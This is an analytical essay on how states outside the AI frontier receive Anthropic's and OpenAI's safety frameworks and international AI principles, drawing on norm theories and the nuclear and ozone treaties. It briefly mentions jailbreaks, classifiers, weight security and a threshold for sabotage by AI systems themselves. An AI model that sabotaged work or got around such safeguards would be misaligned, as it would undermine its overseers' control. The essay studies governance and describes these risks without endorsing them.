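# How states outside the AI frontier receive developers' safety frameworks and international AI principles

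## The rules, their authors and the states that did not write them

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards or limits follow if a model has them. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December. Both work at the frontier, a term for the most capable AI systems at a given time and for the companies that build them. Governments have meanwhile agreed on declarations, recommendations and United Nations resolutions about how states and companies should develop and use AI. These international AI principles are mostly non-binding.

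Most states did not help write the company frameworks, and many played only a small part in writing the international principles. A government such as Kenya's or Vietnam's can see these rules as sensible precautions against dangers that would reach its own population, as a way to protect someone else's lead in AI, or as both.

A company's framework binds only that company, and only as far as the company chooses. A US government order, such as an export control on chips, binds firms subject to American law and can suddenly cut off a foreign customer. An agreement among states binds, at most, those that ratify it. Anthropic did not write the export controls and cannot lift them, though an official who resents them may well blame the thresholds in Anthropic's framework.

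### What a safety framework contains

A developer's safety framework has four parts: a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, a safeguard that applies if it has, and someone with the authority to decide.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has four thresholds. The simplest concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A harder threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses that one if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by the systems themselves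 becomes a plausible danger. The fourth covers automated research.

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It runs evaluations, weighs them with other evidence and argues for its conclusion in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months with some redactions.

For known weapons, the safeguards include classifiers (automatic filters that screen users' prompts and the model's answers), exemptions for vetted users, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks (prompts that get around the model's refusals). They also include security for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

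Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to watch over its mission. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose the risk anyway. Outside reviewers may comment in public but cannot veto the decision, and no government, American or foreign, has a role in the procedure.

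Anthropic has now said that it met the threshold for automated research. That threshold requires either that models could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or that AI progress is running at double its normal rate, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation, on a trend that seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one, so the gains multiply. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the rate would then bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, whereas doubling the output would give only 18-fold.

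Anthropic declared this threshold met on November 10, 2026, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter that quotes the company's filing with the US securities regulator. It based the finding on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that relies on the American site Gizmodo, gives the same account. METR, an outside evaluator, had already found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR had seen confidential data, whereas a ministry in another country has only the public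 version. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on forecasts of future models, among other things.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has the same basic structure. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must meet five criteria, which The Decoder, a technology news site, lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. The framework sets two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The company documents what a model can do in one report and how well the safeguards work in another, and a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff uses both to make a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, overseen by a committee of the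 board.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model followed this sequence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra*, the first time one of its models had received it. The company judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

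Much of this is about to change. The Free Press Journal reported in August that a rewrite was under way (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. A state that models a law on version 2 may end up with a law based on a text OpenAI has dropped.

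### A pledge that now depends on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, made a central public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in effect from February 24, 2026, replaced that promise with a distinction between what the company will do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends to the whole industry but declines to follow alone.

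The stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put it more bluntly to Time magazine, saying he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reprinted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

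An appendix keeps a conditional version of Anthropic's commitment to pause, so PC Gamer overstated the change when it concluded that the commitment was gone. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them or wait until it can. In other cases it may pause but need not, as Anthropic (2026) spelled out on its policy page in April. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company has since chosen to move the start of training for its next models from November 2026 to January 2027, as a precaution and not in response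 to any incident.

Still, the new pledge is weaker than the old one, as critics noted. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with announcing the change openly but argued that it had broken promises people relied on and made later coordination between companies and governments harder. OpenAI had added an exception of its own a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. An online review titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the framework more sensibly structured than before but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

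For a government outside the United States, this means that the strength of the safeguard now depends partly on the company's judgement about who is ahead. The company bases that judgement largely on information that it alone holds.

### From company policy to agreements among states

Anthropic has long said that risk governance should be "exportable". In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, it said it had hoped that safety policies like its own would become industry standards or inform AI laws. This has partly happened. According to thezvi, Anthropic's policy helped prompt OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and legislators then put the idea into California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the Californian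 law and the European Union's code of practice. A foreign government may therefore encounter a company's idea first as a company policy and later as law in a market where its own firms want to sell.

At a summit they hosted in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained promises from sixteen companies to publish frameworks of this kind. Most of the companies were American, but they included firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

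The principles that states have agreed among themselves are broader and vaguer than developers' safety frameworks. They cover human rights, transparency, accountability and development, but rarely include thresholds that a model might cross. The main ones differ in who drafted them and whether they are binding.

| Text | Date | Drafters | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies | Non-binding recommendation |
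| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | An expert group, then UNESCO's member states | Non-binding recommendation |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | February 2023 | United States | Non-binding declaration |
| Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct | October 2023 | The G7, under Japan's presidency | Voluntary guidance, addressed to developers |
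| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | United Kingdom, with the states it invited | Non-binding declaration |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | United States, with co-sponsors | Non-binding resolution |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity | July 2024 | China, with co-sponsors | Non-binding resolution |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | The Council's members, with outside states such as the United States, Canada and Japan | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it |

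The right-hand column partly explains why states sign so readily, since endorsing a declaration requires little of them. The third column matters more for the argument about power. The United States led the drafting of two of these texts and China led one, which is a more even split than people sometimes assume.

### Which states count as non-leading

A non-leading state is one whose companies do not build frontier systems. Nearly every state qualifies, but a few sit awkwardly.

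China is a close second to the United States in AI. Its companies compete with American ones and its government drafts rival rules, so when it objects to an American rule, it is a competitor as well as a recipient. It makes more sense to count China separately, as a challenger.

The United Kingdom is home to Google DeepMind, one of the strongest AI laboratories, but an American company, Alphabet, owns it. Britain also has a public institute that tests frontier models before release. It is non-leading by the definition, but knows far more about the frontier than most states. France has Mistral, which trains its own large models but does not lead the field. South Korea has several companies that build national models with state support, and its chipmakers supply memory that American AI hardware depends on. The United Arab Emirates has money, energy, data centres and home-built models, but the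 advanced chips in those data centres need American export licences. All four states are non-leading but have something to bargain with, so what they want from a rule may differ a good deal from what a state without computing power or companies wants.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, uses the related term "middle powers" for states that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. This group is narrower than the states outside the AI frontier because it excludes those with no such ambition. The same paper defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. In practice, this means trying to control the computing power, models or data on which the country depends. Dozens of countries now have sovereign AI strategies, but Chatham House thinks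 even the United States and China cannot become fully self-sufficient.

### Three things called parity

Officials who say they want to catch up in AI may have different goals in mind, and the rules affect each goal differently.

Parity in capability means building AI systems as good as the best. Saudi Arabia's aim of becoming an AI superpower by 2030 is an example. Chatham House judges that no middle power can feasibly match the scale and spending of the American and Chinese efforts. Safety frameworks affect this aim mainly through secrecy, because developers guard their model weights and redact information that might speed up others' work.

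Parity in access means using the best systems on the same terms as customers in the leading states. A country can have this without training any models. But the frameworks let companies reserve some capabilities for users they trust, and a company in San Francisco decides who those users are.

Parity in rule-making means sharing in the drafting, with the power to change the text before everyone is asked to sign it. Britain has come closer to this than to parity in capability. A state may also accept rules it had no part in drafting in exchange for chips or early access to a model.

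### Two readings of the same rule

On the universal reading, a rule protects everyone and would be justified whoever had written it. If a rule against helping amateurs make a pathogen would be just as sound coming from Brazil, its American origin is no objection. In this spirit, Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them (Amodei, 2026). An epidemic would also spread to states that lack a frontier company.

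On the instrument reading, a rule serves to preserve its authors' lead or control, whatever its stated purpose. This need not imply bad faith, because a rule can entrench a lead without anyone intending it to. The frameworks themselves contain material for this reading. For example, Anthropic gives as one reason for its automated-research threshold that fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". A state content with the present balance will agree with that reason, but a state that hopes to improve its position may wonder why its doing so should count as a danger.

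Proposals from late 2026 raise the same question about control. An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, reports that Amodei wants the US government to have the power to stop the development of models judged too powerful for their developers to control. This might protect Vietnam, but Vietnam would have no say in how the power was used. OpenAI has suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them and what part governments might play, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the figures it has published so far.

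A state can hold both the universal and the instrument reading without contradiction, because the first concerns whether a rule is justified and the second concerns whose position it protects. For its highest threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends securing model weights against even teams backed by top-tier states. This protection keeps terrorists from obtaining a model that could help them build weapons, and it also keeps a foreign ministry of science from obtaining that model. Anthropic adds that developers inside a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, so who can join matters a great deal.

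A government can also accept one part of a rule and reject another. It might agree that the biological threshold is sound for everyone but reject the arrangement under which two officers of an American company decide whether a model has crossed it. That position is coherent, but counting signatures would not show it.

### Five forms of reception

Reception is what a state does with a rule it did not write. The state can adopt, adapt, contest, ignore or replace the rule.

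Brazil adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019, although it was not a member of the organisation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adapts the European idea of heavier duties for riskier uses and combines it with a programme for promoting the country's own industry. Scholars use the term "localization" for this kind of rewriting of a foreign norm to fit local aims and institutions.

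Contesting means objecting to the content or to the process. Britain did so in February 2025, when it declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit and complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. (The objection that a text is too weak is also a form of contest, and an easy one to overlook.)

It is harder to document when a state ignores the rules, because doing so leaves few traces. Israel attended the 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague but did not sign its call to action. Without a stated reason, an outsider can hardly tell whether a state is indifferent or quietly opposed.

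China is the clearest case of a state replacing these principles with its own. In October 2023 it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, which puts more weight on sovereignty and on equal rights to develop AI. Two weeks later it also signed the Bletchley Declaration.

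## What theories of norms and power predict

Some theories of international norms better explain why China signed the Bletchley Declaration, while others better explain why it launched its own initiative. The theories disagree about whether a government adopts a rule it did not write because its peers have done so, because the rule fits its own traditions, because it has a say in what the rule means, or because a powerful state backs it. Scholars developed these theories by studying subjects such as suffrage, regional security and tariffs, so applying them to AI requires inference.

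### The norm life cycle

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. In this account, a norm emerges when committed people campaign for it, "cascades" through the remaining states once enough have adopted it, and eventually becomes so familiar that nobody debates it.

Women's suffrage is one of Finnemore and Sikkink's main cases. By 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls conference in the United States, twenty states had given women the vote, about a third of the states that then existed. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Afterwards, countries did so even without such pressure. The ban on land mines spread faster. Sixty states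 supported it by May 1997, again about a third, and 124 had accepted the treaty by December. From cases like these, Finnemore and Sikkink infer that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. They admit that scholars have not yet explained why tipping happens and cannot predict when it will.

A third of the UN's 193 members is 65 states. Counting to 65 would be a poor test for AI, though, because the General Assembly adopted both of its 2024 AI resolutions without a vote and so passed that mark in a single sitting each time. It matters more which states adopt a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its aim without it. France and Britain were critical to the land-mine ban because they made mines. A state that neither made nor used them was not. By that standard, a hundred non-leading states could endorse limits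 on frontier training and change little while the United States and China stayed out. (South Africa under Nelson Mandela swayed other governments on land mines through its moral standing, so a state can also be critical without owning the thing in question.)

Once a norm passes its tipping point, governments adopt it because they want to belong and be well regarded, and because approval abroad helps them look legitimate at home. Governments least sure of their standing should be the most eager to adopt it. For AI, this predicts that a government with no AI industry and no domestic campaign about AI risk will still sign international principles once its neighbours have.

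In their account of the life cycle, Finnemore and Sikkink also report an argument that norms against bodily harm to innocent people do especially well when the chain from cause to effect is short. If so, a rule against helping amateurs make a pathogen should spread further than a threshold for automated AI research, because the chain from that research to harm is much longer.

### Localization and norm subsidiarity

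In the norm life cycle model, receiving states mostly either follow a norm or don't. Acharya gives them a larger role in *How Ideas Spread*, because local actors adapt foreign ideas to fit their existing beliefs, a process he calls localization. He models this on the rulers of early Southeast Asia, who borrowed the Hindu idea of a universal sovereign because it raised their standing, but kept their older belief in a ruler's innate spiritual energy.

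On this account, localization is likely when local institutions are still strong but cannot handle a new problem. Someone local has to argue for the foreign idea without looking like an agent of outsiders. People must also be able to graft some parts of the idea onto existing practice and prune others. It helps if the result brings the local tradition some recognition abroad.

Acharya tests this on ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. From 1986, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed an Asia-Pacific security body modeled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. ASEAN's governments feared it would threaten their informal, non-binding way of cooperating, and the United States disliked the idea too. A network of Southeast Asian think tanks, in talks with Western scholars, then reworked the proposal. They kept the rejection of deterrence and the principle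 that every power should have a seat, but dropped the legalistic measures and the link between security and domestic politics. This led to the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994. It started without a secretariat and held its annual ministerial meetings only in ASEAN countries.

A few years later, during the Asian financial crisis, Thailand's foreign minister proposed relaxing the rule of non-interference when one member's domestic problems affected its neighbours. The proposal was closer to what powerful states wanted, but it produced only some weak policy instruments. Acharya argues that this was because it left much less room for localization.

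The comparison covers two proposals in one region, and the Thai one asked governments to give up more, so it is hard to tell whether poor fit or how much it asked of them explains the difference. Still, the cases cast doubt on a simple explanation based on power, because the proposal with weaker backing did better.

For AI, localization predicts that a text will spread further if it leaves room for rewriting, even when its sponsors are weak. Regional versions should keep the general principles, drop outside inspection and add local aims. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 comes close to this. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that dozens of experts from across the continent informed the strategy and that it shares some language with the European Union's AI Act. But the strategy sorts risks into environmental risks, system-level risks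 such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. The European Act ranks risks from minimal to unacceptable and has no category for values.

One of Nigeria's draft AI laws fits less well with the idea that governments prune foreign norms to suit local needs. According to Okolo and Raji, the draft has no provisions on sustainability and inclusive growth, which are in the OECD principles and which one would expect a developing country to keep.

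Acharya's later article *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* describes a different response, norm subsidiarity, in which local actors create their own rules to protect their autonomy from neglect or domination by more powerful actors. Unlike localization, which starts from a foreign text, subsidiarity starts from a grievance about what powerful states do or fail to do. Acharya's main case is the 1955 Bandung conference, where India's Jawaharlal Nehru led a group of Asian and African leaders against Cold War alliances.

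States acting this way in AI would write rules on matters the leading states neglect, such as guaranteed access to models or protection against being suddenly cut off. Official statements, such as those India and China issued in 2026, are one place to look for these rules.

### Contestation

Wiener (2017), in *Agency of the governed in global international relations*, asks who gets to argue about a norm. She distinguishes reactive contestation, or objecting to a norm, from proactive contestation, or engaging with it and perhaps changing its meaning. She also distinguishes three kinds of validation: formal, as in official negotiations; habitual, in which people judge a norm by their group's routines; and cultural, in which they judge it by their own background. People with access to all three have the best chance of changing a norm.

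She argues that an order is more legitimate the more chances the people under it have to engage with its norms. Part of this claim is about what ought to count as legitimate, which observation can't refute. But she also draws on development policy research that found people consider a norm more appropriate the more they feel they own it, and that can be tested.

Foreign governments have no formal role in Anthropic's or OpenAI's procedures, so they can do little except engage in reactive contestation, which means objecting to rules that others have written. In a UN drafting session, they can propose amendments. The theory therefore predicts that a government will resist a threshold in a company's framework more than the same threshold in a text it helped to draft. It also predicts that governments given a real say in drafting will propose amendments in place of some of their objections, even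 if the rule remains just as burdensome.

### Hegemonic socialization and the ladder

In a 1990 article, G. John Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan explained the spread of norms mainly by power. They described hegemonic socialization, the process by which leaders of weaker states come to believe in the norms of a hegemon (a state strong enough to set the terms for others) as well as obey them. Persuasion alone seldom achieves this. Often the hegemon uses rewards and threats first and belief follows, or it rebuilds the institutions of a defeated country, as the United States did in West Germany and Japan. Leaders are most receptive after a war or a political crisis, when they need a new source of legitimacy.

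The states that depend most on American chips and security should thus be the most willing to adopt American AI norms. States that were only bargaining would adopt them too, so the test of socialization is whether a state keeps the norms once the incentive is gone. A ministry that quietly dropped its safety rules after securing its chip licences, for example, would not have been socialized.

The historical record is mixed. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, with the United States and Britain following ten to twenty years later. AI poses a further problem because the hegemon keeps changing its policy. The US Commerce Department issued a framework for the worldwide spread of AI chips and models in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind it, so a government that had come to believe in the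 framework would have had to do so without US support.

In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the development economist Ha-Joon Chang argues that Britain and the United States protected their young industries while they were catching up, and that rich countries now press poorer ones to do without such protection. The title comes from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist who accused Britain of growing rich behind tariffs and then preaching free trade to everyone else. The economist Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had looked only at countries that succeeded. If countries that failed had the same tariffs, the tariffs would not explain the success.

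Even if Irwin is right about tariffs, the ladder argument predicts that leaders will call for a rule once they no longer need the practice it restricts, and will exempt what they have already built. It also predicts that states will object more when they stand to lose more, so a state close to a threshold will object more than one with no hope of reaching it. The norm life cycle does not predict this pattern.

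### The instrument argument, premise by premise

Applied to AI, the ladder argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The authors of the rule gain from it.
2. Its costs fall on latecomers.
3. Latecomers had no say in it.
4. So the rule is an instrument for keeping the authors ahead.

People who write rules usually gain from them, as lawmakers do from laws against drunk driving, so a gain alone proves little. The argument holds only if the gain is relative, leaving the rule-writers further ahead of everyone else. The evidence from the companies is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic lost time when they paused, but Anthropic's pledge to delay applies chiefly when it believes it has a significant lead, and a delay then does the least harm to its position.

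Whether the burden falls on latecomers depends on the kind of rule. A company's framework mostly burdens the company itself and the customers it refuses, while export controls burden foreigners by design. It is less clear who bears the burden of compute thresholds, which apply a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of operations.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that compute thresholds fail. Their "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. They note that a compute threshold would miss the models used by Ukraine's military, which run on modest chips and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Limits on chips did not stop DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from training a state-of-the-art model on chips that complied with American export rules. Large firms can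 absorb the cost of reporting, secure facilities and outside evaluators, but small laboratories often cannot. Gupta and Reddie write that for the Global South, this kind of security amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment".

The first half of Gupta and Reddie's case is stronger. If computing power is a bad guide to danger, a rule based on it loses much of its justification even on the universal reading, since it burdens people without protecting them. The second half conflates two rules, and their complaint fits the quotas in the first well but the reporting requirement in the second much less well. The framework of January 2025 would have directly limited latecomers by sorting countries into tiers, with easy access for trusted allies and quotas for many others. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which models developers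 had to report on, but it did not cap what anyone could train. Gupta and Reddie do not identify a laboratory in the Global South that such a reporting threshold stopped.

The premise that latecomers had no say holds for the company frameworks and, to a large extent, for the texts written by groups of rich countries. Okolo and Raji observe that the European Union's AI Act and the OECD principles are gaining influence although most countries of the "Global Majority" had no part in them. (The term refers to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalization and racialization.) They attribute the exclusion to material causes as well as to who was invited. About 37 percent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 percent of people worldwide, and almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. The premise is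 false, however, for UNESCO's recommendation, which its member states negotiated and adopted, and for the UN resolution on capacity-building that China drafted. A critic could reply that a vote in a large assembly gives a state little influence. That may be true, but it is a different claim from having no say and needs its own evidence.

Even if all three premises are true of a rule, the conclusion does not follow, because the universal reading is right that a rule's origin does not determine whether it is sound.

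This reply is logically correct, but it can prove less than its users hope. A foreign ministry that sees only the redacted reports often cannot check whether a threshold is sound, so it has good reason to ask who benefits. Even a sound rule may give power to the wrong people. If a rule's author has a stake in it and the procedure was closed, states are justified in demanding evidence and a say in the rule, but not in rejecting it outright.

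Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, reach a similar position by considering values. They fear that AI rules and systems from the leading powers will impose those powers' outlook on the Global South, and that local ways of understanding AI will not be recognized as knowledge. They borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between restricting someone's options on purpose and making options unavailable by accident. Both can be forms of domination. For example, a country that cannot afford to train its own models will probably have to accept the assumptions built into foreign ones.

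Yet Gwagwa and Mollema grant that Western values "are not wrong per se". They propose a UN-based consensus on the main benefits and harms of AI and on essential standards, so the rules would still apply to everyone but more people would help write them. Their argument is conceptual, and they give no evidence of how governments react. The argument also seems to fit rules about speech or social roles better than a threshold for pathogens, where cultures disagree less about what counts as harm.

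The other main reply to the instrument argument is that some dangers cross borders, so every government has a stake in the safeguards. This reply is convincing for biological weapons and for cyberattacks that spread between networks, but less so for risks that stay where a system is used, such as a biased welfare algorithm. It also shows only that some rule is needed, not whether this one works or who should pay for it. Latecomers can argue that if everyone gains from their compliance, everyone should help fund it.

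### A latecomer and a line at 10^26 operations

A worked example shows what the cost premise depends on. Take a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. A latecomer's largest training run uses 10^24, a hundredth of that, and its computing power grows fivefold a year. After t years it uses 10^24 × 5^t operations, so it meets the rule when

5^t = 100, or t = log 100 / log 5 ≈ 2.9 years.

A leader that is at 10^26 today and also grows fivefold a year has to comply at once, while the latecomer has almost three years before the rule applies to it. When the latecomer reaches the threshold, the leader is at 10^28, still a hundred times ahead. A rule like this is neutral in the sense that it applies to everyone at the same point, and its burden falls on the leader first.

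A size threshold for regulating models puts latecomers at a disadvantage if the leader crossed it before the rule existed. The leader then built its first models of that size without any duty under the rule, kept the profits and learned from its mistakes in private, and the latecomer can do none of this. The dates on which the rule took effect and the leaders crossed the threshold are therefore evidence of whether the rule favors them. In October 2023, when the American executive order set its threshold, no publicly known model had reached it.

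Compliance also takes a larger share of smaller budgets. If tests, security and paperwork cost $10 million, they take up 1 percent of a billion-dollar training budget but 20 percent of a $50 million one. A regulator can correct for this, as California did in SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but puts its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Money does not help if crossing the threshold requires a licence that a foreign authority can refuse.

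A rule that limits chips is different because it changes the growth rate. If quotas cut the latecomer's growth from fivefold to twofold a year, it needs about 6.6 years to reach 10^26. Meanwhile the leader still grows fivefold, so its lead multiplies by 2.5 every year. Reducing the latecomer's paperwork does not make up for that. Such a rule is a barrier whatever its purpose, and its defenders have to show that the danger justifies it.

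A fixed line also favours the latecomer in one way, because training methods improve and the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If efficiency triples annually and the latecomer has access to the better methods, its effective computing power grows fifteenfold a year, and it matches the leader's current model after log 100 / log 15, or about 1.7 years. It is then using only about 1.5 × 10^25 operations and is exempt, although its model is as capable as the one that brought the leader under the rule.

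If the danger lies in the capability, the regulator ought to lower the threshold. The regulator would see this as maintaining the rule, but to a latecomer that had counted on 2.9 years before reaching the threshold and now has 1.7, it would look very much like an attempt to stop it from catching up. Latecomers' reactions may then depend on what the rule offers them in return. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty used a cutoff date to fix which states were privileged, while the ozone treaty gave poorer states extra time and money.

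### Observations that would tell the theories apart

A state's signature is consistent with almost all of these theories, so it is not enough to show which is right. Their predictions differ when one condition changes and the others stay the same. If a government gets a seat on the body that sets a threshold, and the threshold remains just as burdensome, Wiener's theory predicts that the government's objections will soften, while Chang's predicts that they will not. If the United States abandons a rule, states that accepted it as part of a bargain should drop it too, while states that have internalized or localized it should keep it.

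| Theory | When a non-leading state should take up an AI rule | What should happen to the text | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm life cycle | After about a third of states, including the critical ones, have adopted it | States copy it largely as it stands | Late adopters still move only under domestic pressure |
| Localization | When credible local advocates can fit it to existing practice | Local actors prune it and add their own aims | Unaltered texts with powerful sponsors spread further than adaptable ones |
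| Norm subsidiarity | Seldom, if the rule leaves it exposed to domination or neglect | Regional groups write separate rules to protect their autonomy | States that feel excluded write nothing of their own |
| Contestation | When it has regular access to arguments about the rule's meaning | Objections turn into amendments | A real seat makes no difference to its objections |
| Hegemonic socialization | When the hegemon offers rewards, above all after a crisis | The text stays close to the hegemon's version | States drop the rule as soon as the rewards end |
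| Kicking away the ladder | When the rule costs it little or comes with compensation | States near the threshold seek exemptions or delay | States near the threshold object no more than those far below it |

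## How states received earlier rules on nuclear weapons and ozone

Two older treaties allow a rough test of these predictions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits who may have nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Leading states shaped most of the terms in both treaties. India called both discriminatory. It never signed the NPT, but it joined the Montreal Protocol after richer states agreed to change the terms.

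### The cut-off date and the nuclear bargain

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested in October 1964. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It gives up nuclear weapons under Article II and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check, under Article III, that it is not diverting nuclear material to make them. The treaty does not require the five to accept such checks. Any amendment needs the votes of all five, so the other members cannot remove this privilege on their own.

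In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no date for disarmament. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, argues that the treaty would not exist without these two bargains. West Germany, for example, wanted to keep a nuclear programme just short of a bomb. Article IV allowed that because it covered enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to weapons material.

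Ireland, a small neutral country without nuclear weapons, helped create the rule against their spread. It sponsored UN resolutions against proliferation from 1958 onwards, and the General Assembly passed one unanimously in 1961. Ireland's campaign is hard to explain if the Non-Proliferation Treaty was purely an instrument of the five nuclear powers.

Strobe Talbott, the American diplomat who negotiated with India after its 1998 nuclear tests, says in *The Lost Half Century* (Brookings Institution, 2004) that most states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because a ban was the only way to avoid a free-for-all among themselves. He calls the arrangement "lopsided" and says the five recognised nuclear powers never took the disarmament clause seriously. If he is right, concern about neighbours led states to join more than the five powers' promises did.

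The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their weapons, yet the treaty's members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and almost all of them have stayed. Staying is weak evidence that they are content with the treaty, since a state that leaves invites suspicion and sanctions. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### "Nuclear apartheid" and the replies to it

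India sat on the committee that negotiated the NPT. Its delegate compared the nuclear powers to an emperor who banned drinking while he was a drunkard. After China's test, India asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for security guarantees and got none. The treaty's cut-off date then made China a recognized nuclear-weapon state and excluded India. A seat in the negotiations did not soften India's objections, which fits poorly with Wiener's theory of contestation, although the seat never gave India the power to change the clause it minded most.

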